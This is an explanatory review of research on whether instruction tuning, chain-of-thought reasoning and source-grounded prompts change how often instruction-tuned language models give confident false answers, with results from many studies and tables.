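# Can grounded, step-by-step instructions reduce confident non-factual answers from instruction-tuned language models?

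## What is a confident non-factual answer, and why do instruction-tuned models give them?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes state false things fluently and confidently. Researchers usually call this hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large openly available model, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

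Each of those dates is a non-factual answer, meaning one that contradicts real-world facts, and none includes a warning to the reader. The condition "if you know" is about the simplest possible instruction against such errors, and it failed all three times. Researchers have tried much more elaborate instructions, but whether those work depends partly on what counts as an error and where the errors come from.

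### What the terms cover

The word "hallucination" is used both for answers that contradict the world and for answers that contradict a text the user supplied. Researchers call agreement with the supplied text faithfulness. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a document that puts the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If a user asks where the Games took place according to the document and the model answers Paris, the answer is factual but unfaithful. The faithful answer would be Mars, which is false.

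Bang and colleagues would go further and reserve "hallucination" for output that conflicts with the training data or the input. By their definition, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 is out of date, not hallucinating, when it names Tokyo as the latest Olympic host city. The answer is still non-factual and would mislead a reader as much as a hallucination would. Their other example counts as an error under any definition, because the model describes the unique collections of a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist when a user asks about it.

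Truthfulness, which means matching the facts, also differs from honesty, which means matching what the model itself represents as true, so far as anyone can measure that. A model can be honest and wrong because the knowledge it picked up in training may include false beliefs, as Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stick to What You Know*. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, cite several studies in which models gave wrong answers even though the right ones were present internally. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) applies this distinction to training and considers three explanations for a drop in accuracy: the model has lost the fact, it has failed to retrieve a fact it could still recognise, or it has phrased the right answer in a way that the scoring misses. The difference matters for prompting because an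 instruction might help a model retrieve a fact it holds, but it can't supply a fact that neither the model nor the prompt contains.

"Confident" has three senses in this literature. One is the probability inside the model. Language models write in small pieces of text called tokens and assign a probability to every candidate for the next one. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, use an existing method that turns these probabilities into an uncertainty score for a whole claim $C$:

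$$u(C) = 1 - \prod_{x \in C} \frac{P(\text{same meaning as } x)}{P(\text{same meaning as } x) + P(\text{contradicts } x)}$$

For each token $x$ in the claim, the method computes how much of the probability on the model's most likely alternatives preserves the meaning. If a model puts 0.6 on "1912" as a founding date and 0.3 on various other years, that token contributes 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, and the claim can be no more certain than that.

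Confidence can also mean a stated percentage ("I am 90% sure") or a tone without hedges such as "perhaps" and "I think". An answer can be confident in one sense but not in another. The birthday answers had no hedge and no percentage, but the model gave three different dates in three attempts, which suggests that its probability was spread over many dates. A non-factual answer is confident, then, if it comes without a warning that it may be wrong, or if the model assigns it a high probability of being right, whether stated or internal.

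### What instruction tuning is

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using a very large corpus. The result, called a base model, continues whatever passage it receives, and it already produces some falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model that fits its training text well will still make errors, even if the text contains none. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which can't be inferred from a pattern, they expect an error rate at least as high as the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the corpus. If that share is 20%, the base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

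Next comes instruction tuning, in which developers train the base model on requests paired with good responses (supervised fine-tuning). They usually add a stage that favours the responses people, or another model, preferred. One common technique, direct preference optimization, trains on pairs of better and worse responses. The resulting instruction-tuned model answers questions where a base model might have continued the list of questions. Tuning adds rather little knowledge. It mostly shapes when the model answers, in how much detail and how assertively, all of which affect whether it confidently states falsehoods.

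### How tuning can add falsehoods

Instruction tuning can teach a model to give confident non-factual answers when a "good response" in the tuning data contains facts that the base model never learned. Wu and colleagues found an example in LIMA, a well-regarded tuning dataset, where a response supports a claim about the migration of brain glial cells with the citation "(Klämbt, 2009)". A base model has probably never learned that reference, so the example cannot teach it to recall the source. The model may instead learn that expert answers include a surname and a year.

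In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues tested this idea on Llama-2 7B, a small model from Meta. They had it write biographies and scored them with FActScore, the percentage of individual claims that an automatic fact-checker finds supported. The base model scored 39.1 unaided and 55.4 with access to retrieved documents. Training it on its own unaided biographies gave a score of 37.9, and training it on the more accurate, retrieval-aided ones gave 35.7. When they used preference training to push the model towards the retrieval-aided biographies and away from its unaided ones, the score fell to 23.5. Training on more accurate text made the model less accurate, presumably because it was learning to assert things it could not recall.

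Becker and colleagues isolated the same factor in Qwen 3 4B. They fixed the prompts, the number of ordinary responses and the number of refusals in the tuning data, and varied only the share of factual claims that the base model could already recall. They asked each version for biographies of 500 people. With only known claims in training, the model declined 214 of the requests, and the checker supported 51.8% of the claims in the rest. With half the claims unknown, it declined 13, and support fell to 39.5%. All three versions had seen the same 302 refusals in training, so the unknown claims seem to have outweighed those examples. Oddly, support was almost the same (39.1%) when all the claims were unknown. The experiment covered one model and one dataset, and the responses also differed somewhat in how many claims they contained.

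Training a model on facts it doesn't know can also make it less accurate on facts it does. Kaplan and colleagues reproduced a result from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024), using Qwen 2.5 1.5B and short factual questions. They sorted facts into those the model always got right and those it never did, trained on 8,000 of each, and tested on held-out known facts. Accuracy on these reached 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. When they trained on known facts alone, accuracy stayed near 96%.

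Their explanation is interference. They invented places and assigned them to countries, giving some places realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others random identifiers. Tuning on a million facts about places with realistic names lowered accuracy on real cities by 39 points, while tuning on a million facts about places with random identifiers lowered it by at most 4. If tuning merely instilled a habit of always answering, both sets should have done similar harm. But the test covers only questions that the model once answered correctly, so it cannot rule out a habit of guessing on the rest. The disappearance of refusals in Becker's experiment looks very much like such a habit, so interference and guessing probably both occur.

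Wu and colleagues tested removing unfamiliar material by cutting the most uncertain quarter of claims from a tuning set. This raised the biography scores of Llama-3.1-8B by between 3 and 21 points, though the answers became less informative. Other results are weaker evidence that removing unfamiliar material helps. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, kept the 5% of a dataset that best combined familiarity with quality, and the biography score rose from 42.4 to 50.3. But three filters that ignore familiarity reached about 48 with the same amount of data, so most of that gain seems to come from training on far fewer examples.

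The preference stage brings a different problem, which is that raters, human or automatic, tend to like long and detailed answers. Lin and colleagues followed the larger Llama-2 70B through a standard recipe:

| Model | Biography score | Correct facts per answer | Wrong facts per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, shown five examples | 53.1 | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
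| After preference training | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| Meta's own chat version | 33.2 | 23.4 | 43.6 |

The tuned models gave more correct facts as well as more wrong ones, but an increasing share of the additional material was invented. The base model had five worked examples in its prompt, which may partly explain the first drop in accuracy, from the base model to the supervised one. The examples don't explain the second drop, from supervised to preference training.

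### Evidence that tuning removes falsehoods

Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came to the opposite conclusion in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics: The Mirage of Hallucination Detection*. From a set of 37 models, they compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, using paired significance tests on two datasets. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, and FaithDial has conversations in which the model should stick to supplied knowledge. The two metrics they consider more reliable, a trained classifier called Critic and a GPT-4 judge, showed a significant difference after tuning on both datasets, which they interpreted as a reduction in hallucination. Two cruder overlap metrics showed no significant change on FaithDial.

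This is evidence, but only the TruthfulQA half concerns non-factual answers, because FaithDial measures faithfulness. The tests give p-values without effect sizes, so the improvement could be large or trivial.

The two bodies of work can both be right, because they test models on different tasks. A TruthfulQA question has a well-known wrong answer, which a base model tends to repeat because it is common on the internet. Training on preferred answers can suppress such errors, and Kalai and colleagues note that methods of this kind reduce conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. With the biography of an obscure actor, there is no popular error to suppress, but a model pushed to give detail fills gaps in its knowledge with invented facts. Results from Lin's own models are consistent with this explanation. Preference training lowered their biography scores but barely changed their accuracy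 on multiple-choice TruthfulQA, which went from 30.8% to 30.5%.

Abstention, or declining to answer, explains some of the rest. Kulkarni and colleagues noticed that Google's Gemma models often declined, and that Critic and the GPT-4 judge gave these refusals good scores. In *Mitigating Hallucinations of Large Language Models via Knowledge Consistent Alignment*, Wan, Huang and colleagues (2024) deliberately replaced training responses that went beyond the base model's knowledge with refusals. The hallucination rate of Llama-2 7B on a sample of TruthfulQA questions fell from 64% to 49%. Newer tuning recipes may also increase refusals. Becker and colleagues tested the published stages of OLMo 3 7B, and on the 500 biographies its refusals rose from 9 after supervised tuning to 200 after preference training and 229 after reinforcement learning. The share of supported claims in the remaining answers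 rose from 30.7% to 51.8%. On a second test, where the model declined at most 29 of 500 requests, that share hardly changed (77.9% to 78.5%). The large improvement occurred only on the test where refusals rose sharply, which suggests that the model had mainly stopped attempting the biographies it would have got wrong.

The measured effect of instruction tuning on factual accuracy can also depend on when training stops. When Kaplan and colleagues tuned a model on ordinary instruction data, the base model got 82.0% of the held-back facts right, accuracy reached as high as 86.9% in the runs they compared, and standard tuning finished at 79.5%. A before-and-after comparison could therefore show a gain or a loss.

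Most of these experiments used small or older models, and the best current ones do much better. In *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, Voss (2026) reported that rate for Google's model on a benchmark of factual questions, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% correctly. The 45% threshold excludes models that make few errors because they decline nearly every question. Scoring rules that reward guessing have the opposite effect, encouraging developers to build models that guess rather than decline.

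Someone using a finished model cannot change how its developers tuned it. They can change the prompt, and researchers have tried four main kinds of instruction:

- Reason in steps: write out the intermediate reasoning before the answer.
- Tie the steps to facts: connect each statement to something checkable, such as a document or a named source.
- Check the draft: question the first answer, then revise or withdraw it.
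- Decline when unsure: say "I don't know" when the answer would be a guess.

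## Does asking for step-by-step reasoning make answers more factual?

A step-by-step instruction asks the model to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. The best-known version adds the line "Let's think step by step". Since 2024 developers have also trained models, called reasoning models, to do this without being asked, though the user may not see the reasoning. Some of these models let the user switch the reasoning off, so researchers can compare the same model with and without it.

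In most of these comparisons, step-by-step reasoning makes answers somewhat more accurate, mainly because it helps a model retrieve facts it has already learned. It also turns some correct answers into wrong ones. Asking for it makes very little difference when the model already reasons without being asked. In the most direct test, the instruction raised accuracy by less than one percentage point.

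### Working out an answer and recalling one

Step-by-step reasoning is useful when the answer follows from information the model can easily supply. To find the number of minutes in a week, for example, a model can write 7 × 24 = 168 and then 168 × 60 = 10,080. Each step is easy, and the second uses the written result of the first.

Arithmetic and logic can't answer "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?", a question from SimpleQA, which is a set of short and deliberately difficult factual questions. Other questions require both recall and reasoning. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, also used FRAMES, a set that includes questions like which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. Answering that takes two recalled facts and a small step to join them.

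Reasoning helps models far more with working out an answer than with recalling a fact. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with its usual reasoning and with the reasoning left blank. Reasoning raised accuracy from 25.9% to 80.9% on competition mathematics. It raised accuracy from 45.2% to 60.1% on TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, and from 24.6% to 30.7% on a set of real Google queries.

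Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on what reasoning can do for recall. The model writes its own reasoning, so the reasoning can't carry more information about the right answer than the model already contains. Suppose a question has $m$ equally likely answers and the model holds an amount of information $I$ about which is right. Then however long it reasons,

$$\Pr[\text{not correct}] \ge 1 - \frac{I + \log 2}{\log m}$$

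For the birthday of someone the model has never read about, $m$ is 365 and $I$ is zero, so the model must fail at least 88% of the time. This bound is loose, since blind guessing would fail 99.7% of the time. Declining to answer counts as a failure here, so the bound limits accuracy but doesn't by itself predict how many false answers the model will give.

This is a strong argument against expecting reasoning to supply missing facts. It doesn't apply when the model has stored a fact but fails to produce it, which turns out to be common. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 models had stored each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and whether they could recall it. A fact counted as stored if the model could usually complete it after seeing the original passage up to that point. It counted as known only if the model could usually answer four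 questions about it, two in each direction (for example, where the band Oasis played its first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club).

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of the facts without reasoning, but only 11–12% with it. Across the models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly, compared with 5–20% of the facts it did not seem to have stored. Reasoning also helped most with the facts that were hardest to recall. It improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages and by 11.3 points for those from popular pages.

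The high storage figures are probably partly due to the use of Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour in training. On more obscure material, more of the errors would come from facts the model lacks, and reasoning would help less.

### How reasoning can help with a single fact

Reasoning can help a model recall simple facts, such as where Oasis first played, which is a little strange. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two mechanisms for this, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

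One way that reasoning improves accuracy does not depend on what the reasoning contains. Researchers replaced the model's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length before it answered. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with this filler on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on simple questions about named entities. Ordinary reasoning scored 27.9% and 56.9%, so the filler produced most of the gain when the model gave a single answer. Writing the phrase only once helped less, which suggests that the model was using the extra tokens for additional computation. On the SimpleQA questions, the benefit peaked at about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

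The other mechanism depends on the content of the reasoning. When the researchers asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla with reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and reached Birendra. The researchers then deleted the fact that gave away the answer from that list and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning off, and it answered correctly. When given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. Recalling related facts seems to make the missing one easier to retrieve.

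When Gekhman and colleagues allowed up to 100 attempts at each question, real reasoning did better than the filler, so the content does matter. But the filler result is still a reason not to treat the written steps as the grounds for an answer, because a model can reach the right fact after steps that contribute no evidence for it.

### The 2023 baseline

Early evidence on step-by-step prompts was discouraging. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) used Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 2 70B Chat as a baseline for their self-checking method. They asked 56 questions such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?" and compared the answers with Wikidata, a public database.

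Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt lowered precision, the share of listed names that were correct, from 0.12 to 0.08. The lists roughly doubled in length, and nearly all the added names were wrong. Wrong names per answer rose from 3.93 to 8.92, while correct ones rose from 0.55 to 0.75. On harder lists drawn from Wikipedia categories, precision fell from 0.05 to 0.03.

This result deserves little weight today. The model is old, and the prompt told it to list only the answers, separated by commas, which conflicts with asking it to reason. An automatic name recogniser then pulled the answers out of the text. If the model mentioned a politician in its reasoning to rule her out, the recogniser may have counted her as an answer. The same researchers also tested biographies, where the score covers every claim in the text. There the prompt barely changed the share of supported claims,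 which went from 41.3% to 41.1%.

### Switching reasoning on and off

Newer experiments avoid this problem by scoring only the final answer. In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran five sizes of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba, on TriviaQA with thinking on and off, and compared the results for each question. With the 8B model, thinking corrected a wrong answer on 11.74% of questions and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 7.50%.

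Both figures are shares of all the questions. The paper's introduction could suggest otherwise, but the four possible outcomes in its results add up to 100%. Accuracy therefore rose by about four points, from 52.18% to 56.42%, while 19% of the answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. With thinking, the model corrected about a quarter of the answers it had got wrong and lost about one in seven of those it had got right. All five model sizes improved overall, by 3.7 to 6.9 points, but each lost some correct answers.

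When asked which country administers Christmas Island, the model correctly answered Australia without thinking, but with thinking it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. Some of the other changes may be due to chance, because the models sampled their answers at random and two runs in the same mode would also differ. But chance would improve some answers and worsen others, so it can't easily explain a gain at every model size.

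A false answer and "I don't know" lower accuracy by the same amount. Zhao and colleagues counted them separately for six models on 800 SimpleQA questions. The last column below gives the share of attempted answers that were wrong, calculated from their figures.

| Model | Correct, off → on (%) | Wrong, off → on (%) | Wrong among attempts, off → on (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 55 → 26 |
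| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 85 → 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 70 → 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 62 → 64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 95 → 90 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 92 → 91 |

Reasoning made the two OpenAI models much more reliable when they answered. For the other four, it mostly changed how often they answered. Gemini attempted far more questions and got more of them right and more of them wrong. The Qwen models attempted fewer, so their false answers fell even though they recalled nothing more. (The prompts for Claude also differed slightly between the two modes.)

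Once a model is already reasoning, giving it more time to reason helps less. Zhao and colleagues tested 14 models and found that longer reasoning mostly left accuracy unchanged. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote over eight times as many reasoning tokens at higher settings, with almost no change in accuracy. GPT-5 mini's false answers on SimpleQA rose by over 15 points as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. Gemini 2.5's accuracy did rise at first, apparently because the smallest reasoning budget cut the model off before it had finished.

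These experiments all vary reasoning that developers trained into the model. Typing "think step by step" is a weaker intervention. Ma and Hewitt added that phrase to the prompts of four models that already reason, and correct recall rose by 0.8 points on average. The strongest of the four, GPT-5.2, improved from 90.8% to 91.5% on TriviaQA and from 57.0% to 58.1% on the Google queries. They take this as a sign that models don't reason their best about facts by default. That seems right, but the phrase does little to correct the problem. Training GPT-OSS-20B on trivia, with a reward for correct answers, raised its TriviaQA score by 9.9 points, while adding the phrase raised it by 1.1.

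Asking for step-by-step reasoning can help more when a model has no built-in reasoning. When Calderon and colleagues used chain-of-thought prompts with Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of facts that a model stored but could not recall peaked at 33%, compared with 40% without the prompts.

The models in these comparisons are at least a generation old, and the evidence on newer ones is less direct. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 when neither could consult documents. It gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score was slightly lower, within the margin of error. This comparison can't show what reasoning contributed, because it is between two models rather than two reasoning settings. But Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers changed in the same way when its reasoning was turned on.

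### Why studies of reasoning models disagree

Two studies from May 2025 reached different answers on whether reasoning models hallucinate more than ordinary ones. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, found that the answer depends on how the model was trained. Some developers first train a model on long worked examples of reasoning, then use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to problems such as mathematics. All four models trained in both stages improved on SimpleQA and TriviaQA. DeepSeek-R1 scored 28.5% on SimpleQA, compared with 23.8% for the ordinary DeepSeek-V3. Qwen3-32B rose from 61.1% to 65.1% on TriviaQA with thinking on, almost exactly what Wang and colleagues found for the same model.

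Models given only part of the training did worse. Reinforcement learning without the worked examples lowered one 7B model's TriviaQA score from 45.4% to 15.5%. Distillation, in which a model learns only by imitating a stronger one's reasoning, lowered the average score of each of the five models in that group by 0.4 to 9.6 points. Yao and colleagues noticed that models with incomplete training tended to repeat the same flawed idea in different words or give a final answer that didn't match their reasoning. The 30-point fall on TriviaQA looks more like that kind of breakdown than a loss of factual knowledge.

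Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared six pairs of models and found that the reasoning versions hallucinated more on all three tests. They attribute this to training rewards that depend only on the final answer and so don't penalize false statements in the reasoning. Also, if a model always gives the same wrong answer, its reward is always zero, so training doesn't move it towards a better one.

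The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because four of the six reasoning models that Li and Ng tested were made by distillation, which reduced factual accuracy in both studies. They disagree most clearly over DeepSeek-R1, which did better than DeepSeek-V3 in one study and worse in the other. The choice of tests may explain this. The questions in SimpleQA and TriviaQA ask for a fact, while those in TruthfulQA, which Li and Ng used, tend to draw out popular misconceptions. Li and Ng's HaluEval test also requires the model to pick the true answer from two candidates. Reasoning could plausibly help a model find a fact and also lead it towards a false answer that sounds right, though neither study tests this directly.

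*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites both studies as consistently finding more hallucination in reasoning models. This misreads Yao and colleagues, whose fully trained models all improved.

### False statements inside the reasoning

When reasoning makes an answer less factual, the error often starts with a false statement partway through. Li and Ng read 200 HaluEval cases that DeepSeek-V3 got right and DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, and traced most of the errors to incorrect reasoning steps. Because they selected only cases where R1 did worse, their analysis doesn't show how often reasoning fails.

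Gekhman and colleagues measured the effect on a larger scale by checking each fact in the model's reasoning with a web search. On SimpleQA, 41.4% of answers were correct when all the facts in the reasoning were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. The gap was wider on the entity questions, at 71.1% compared with 32.2%. Hard questions could cause both false steps and false answers, so they also compared different attempts at the same question. A gap remained, though it was apparently smaller, which suggests that false steps themselves contribute to false answers.

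When reasoning step by step, a model may even misstate a fact that it gets right when asked about it separately. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 2,500 problems to each of two small Qwen3 models. When a final answer was wrong, a larger model located the faulty step and, if the error was factual, rewrote that step as a separate question for the small model. Nearly 70% of the hallucinations concerned facts that the small model could state correctly in isolation. The researchers conclude that the surrounding reasoning had misled it.

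That figure may be too high because the experiment began with steps that had already gone wrong, and a second try in the original context might sometimes have succeeded too. The problems also came from a dataset that the same researchers use for mathematical training, so the "facts" in them may differ from facts like an award winner's name. But the finding fits the Christmas Island example, where the model had the right answer until it started to reason.

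Once a wrong answer appears in the reasoning, the model tends to return to it. Zhao and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-OSS-20B reasoned about when a researcher had received an honour. It began with "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details, and ended up fairly confident in 2005, which was wrong. In the SimpleQA errors they examined, the false answer first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at the low setting and 17% of the way through at the high one, so longer reasoning left more room to build on the mistake.

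Removing reasoning that contains false statements helps. When Gekhman and colleagues simulated keeping only the attempts whose stated facts had all passed the web check, expected accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 27.9% to 31.3%. But the check relied on a search engine, and a model that is simply asked to think step by step has no outside source to check its facts against.

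## Does tying each step to a source or a given fact help?

Grounded instructions are meant to keep false statements out of a model's reasoning by tying each step to a named source, a fact in the question, or a document.

How much it helps to tie each step to a source or a given fact depends mostly on whether the evidence is available to the model. Telling a model to answer "according to Wikipedia" when it can't open Wikipedia makes it quote more, but hardly changes how often it is right. Having it mark the key facts in a question raises accuracy by two to three points on most tasks, though this only uses facts the user has already supplied. Web search helps far more because it can bring in facts the model never learned. But a model with search can still misreport its sources. On one hard test, the best model either misreported a source or cited a faulty one about 30% of the time.

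### Naming a source from memory

In *According to*, Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023) added phrases such as "Answer according to Wikipedia" to factual questions. The models could not look anything up, but their training data very probably included Wikipedia, and large models memorise some passages word for word. The researchers hoped that naming Wikipedia would steer a model towards that text and away from less reliable material.

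To measure whether this worked, the researchers created QUIP, short for "quoted information precision". It is the share of a text that appears verbatim in a chosen corpus:

$$\mathrm{QUIP}(Y;C) = \frac{\text{number of 25-character runs in } Y \text{ that occur in } C}{\text{number of 25-character runs in } Y}$$

Here $Y$ is the model's text and $C$ is the corpus. The runs are about five words long and overlap, so a text of 100 characters contains 76 of them. Complete Wikipedia pages score 99.9%. Random documents from a large training corpus score about 17%, because common phrases appear in many texts.

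The formula doesn't measure whether a sentence is true. Suppose a model copies a 100-character sentence from Wikipedia but changes one digit of a date. At most 25 of the 76 runs include that digit, so the false sentence still scores at least 67%, while a true sentence in the model's own words could score much lower.

Answers with higher quotation scores tend to be more accurate. Weller and colleagues read 50 answers in each of four score bands and found hallucinations in 20% of those that scored below 25%, 22% of those between 25% and 50%, 12% of those between 50% and 75%, and 6% of those above 75%. But this doesn't show that quoting made the answers more accurate. The models also quoted more when a question concerned things that often appear together in the training text, and models tend to know those facts best, so the popularity of a topic could explain both the extra quotation and the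 lower error rate.

In ChatGPT's results, quoting and accuracy are only loosely connected. The Google queries are real searches from the Natural Questions dataset, and all figures are percentages.

| Added to the question | QUIP, Google queries | Accuracy, Google queries | Accuracy, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.8 | 32.9 | 77.8 |
| "Answer according to Wikipedia." | 34.3 | 34.8 | 78.8 |
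| Use only information attributable to Wikipedia | 37.0 | 33.9 | 76.6 |
| "I found some results for that on Wikipedia. Here's a direct quote:" | 33.8 | 27.6 | 70.1 |
| "As an expert editor for Wikipedia, I am confident in the following answer." | 33.0 | 30.2 | 73.2 |
| Use no information from Wikipedia | 32.0 | 32.0 | 76.9 |

The instruction that produced the most quoting raised accuracy by one point on the Google queries but lowered it by about one point on TriviaQA, where it did slightly worse than the instruction to avoid Wikipedia. It also left the average QUIP score in the range where Weller and colleagues had found the most hallucinations.

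Giving the model an expert's tone did not improve its accuracy. The two prompts written as if the model had already found a quotation, or was already confident, lowered accuracy by 2.7 to 7.7 points. The scoring may explain some of this drop, since an answer has to match the reference answer exactly, and a long quotation that contains the reference answer may be marked wrong.

Results were somewhat better for other models and subjects. With text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, the number of correct answers to the Google queries rose by about 21%. On questions about US tax cases, telling ChatGPT to use the tax code raised its quoting from 4.4% to 13.3% and its accuracy from 52% to 55%. On US medical licensing exam questions, naming PubMed, a database of medical research, raised accuracy from 53.3% to 54.0%.

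On the short factual questions, the models answered before explaining, so any quotations in the explanation came too late to guide the answer. QUIP measured only the explanation. When asked what "only you can" do according to Smokey Bear, the mascot of a campaign against forest fires, one model answered "Only you can remember" instead of "prevent forest fires". Its explanation briefly discussed human memory. Without the instruction, the model answered "Only you can see me", and its explanation matched Wikipedia less closely.

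*Verifiable by Design* (2024) trains models to quote from their training data instead of just asking them to, and it uses the same score, QUIP. It therefore has the same limitation, because a higher QUIP score shows that a model quotes more but doesn't show whether it picks the right thing to quote.

### Marking the facts in the question

A model can use a fact in the question more easily than one in its memory, because it only has to find the fact in the text. In Highlighted Chain of Thought, which Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) introduced in *HoT*, the model first repeats the question with numbered tags around the key facts. It then writes a step-by-step answer, putting the matching tag around each use of those facts. Software can turn the tags into coloured highlights for the reader.

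One test problem is to find the maximum value of $ab^2c^3d^4$ when $a+b+c+d=10$, with the added condition that $a=10$ and $b=c=d=0$. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, Gemini 1.5 Flash did not apply the added condition and answered over 27,000, roughly the maximum without it. With tags, it marked the condition, substituted the zeros and answered 0. The benchmark counts 0 as correct, but the problem also states that all four numbers are positive, so a more careful answer might have pointed out the contradiction.

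A short instruction isn't enough to make models tag reliably, so the prompt also contains eight worked examples, which the researchers prepared separately for each dataset:

1. They tagged 15 questions and answers by hand. A phrase counted as a key fact if the question became unanswerable without it, and every tag in an answer had to match one in the question.
2. GPT-4o wrote ordinary step-by-step answers to eight random questions from the dataset.
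3. GPT-4o then added tags to those eight questions and answers, using the 15 hand-tagged pairs as a guide.

The comparison prompt used the same eight questions and answers without tags. This is a much fairer baseline than a bare "think step by step", because both versions show the model how to solve that kind of problem. The average gains in accuracy over ordinary step-by-step prompting were:

| Tasks | Models | Gain (points) |
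|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (4 datasets) | 5 | 2.61 |
| Question answering and reading comprehension (5) | 5 | 2.58 |
| Logical reasoning (5) | 5 | 2.53 |
| Hard or very long problems (5) | 4 | 2.03 |
| Altered puzzles and mathematics (3) | 4 | 11.38 as published; 9.0 recalculated |

The published figure for the last group appears to contain an error. For one model, Nguyen and colleagues give an average of 40.50 for three baseline scores of 65.00, 41.12 and 44.00, but those scores average 50.04. Correcting this cuts that model's gain from 18.58 points to 9.04, and the gain across the four models to 9.0. The datasets are also small. Judging from the percentages, they contain about 80, 34 and 50 problems, so a gain of nearly nine points on the 34-problem set is three more correct answers.

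Still, it makes sense that the gain was largest here. The datasets take familiar problems and change a condition, so a model that reproduces the familiar solution gets them wrong. Tagging draws the model's attention to the changed condition. On ordinary tasks, models overlook less, and the gains are smaller and less consistent. Llama 3.1 70B got slightly worse at arithmetic on average, mainly because it lost 3.9 points on one dataset.

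Some of the benefit may come from repeating the question. Across 17 datasets and two Gemini models, accuracy averaged 85.4% with ordinary step-by-step prompting, 85.9% when the model repeated the question first, and 87.2% with the full method, which also adds tags. The tags seem to help beyond repetition, though part of the gain remained even when the tags in the examples were scrambled.

Nearly all these tasks test whether a model uses the facts it is given. They can reveal errors such as ignoring a condition, contradicting the passage or making a calculation mistake. They can't show whether tagging would help with the question about Kalai's birthday, which contains no fact that leads to the answer.

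Two of the datasets do require outside knowledge. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that depend on unstated general knowledge, and GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions. The average gain was 4.9 points on StrategyQA and 3.3 on GPQA Diamond. But the StrategyQA figure includes a 15.1-point gain for Llama 3.1 70B, and the other four models gained only 2.4 on average. These gains hint at some benefit for recall, perhaps because marking the important terms helps a model retrieve related facts, but neither test separates failures of recall from failures of reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues also report fewer hallucinations, though the size of the reduction differs between their two measures.

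### Training a model to use the structure

Models with one or two billion parameters couldn't place the tags properly even with examples. Nguyen and colleagues therefore fine-tuned two of them on 3,187 tagged answers from Gemini 1.5 Pro, and separate copies on 3,187 untagged ones. They tested all the versions on five datasets not in the training data.

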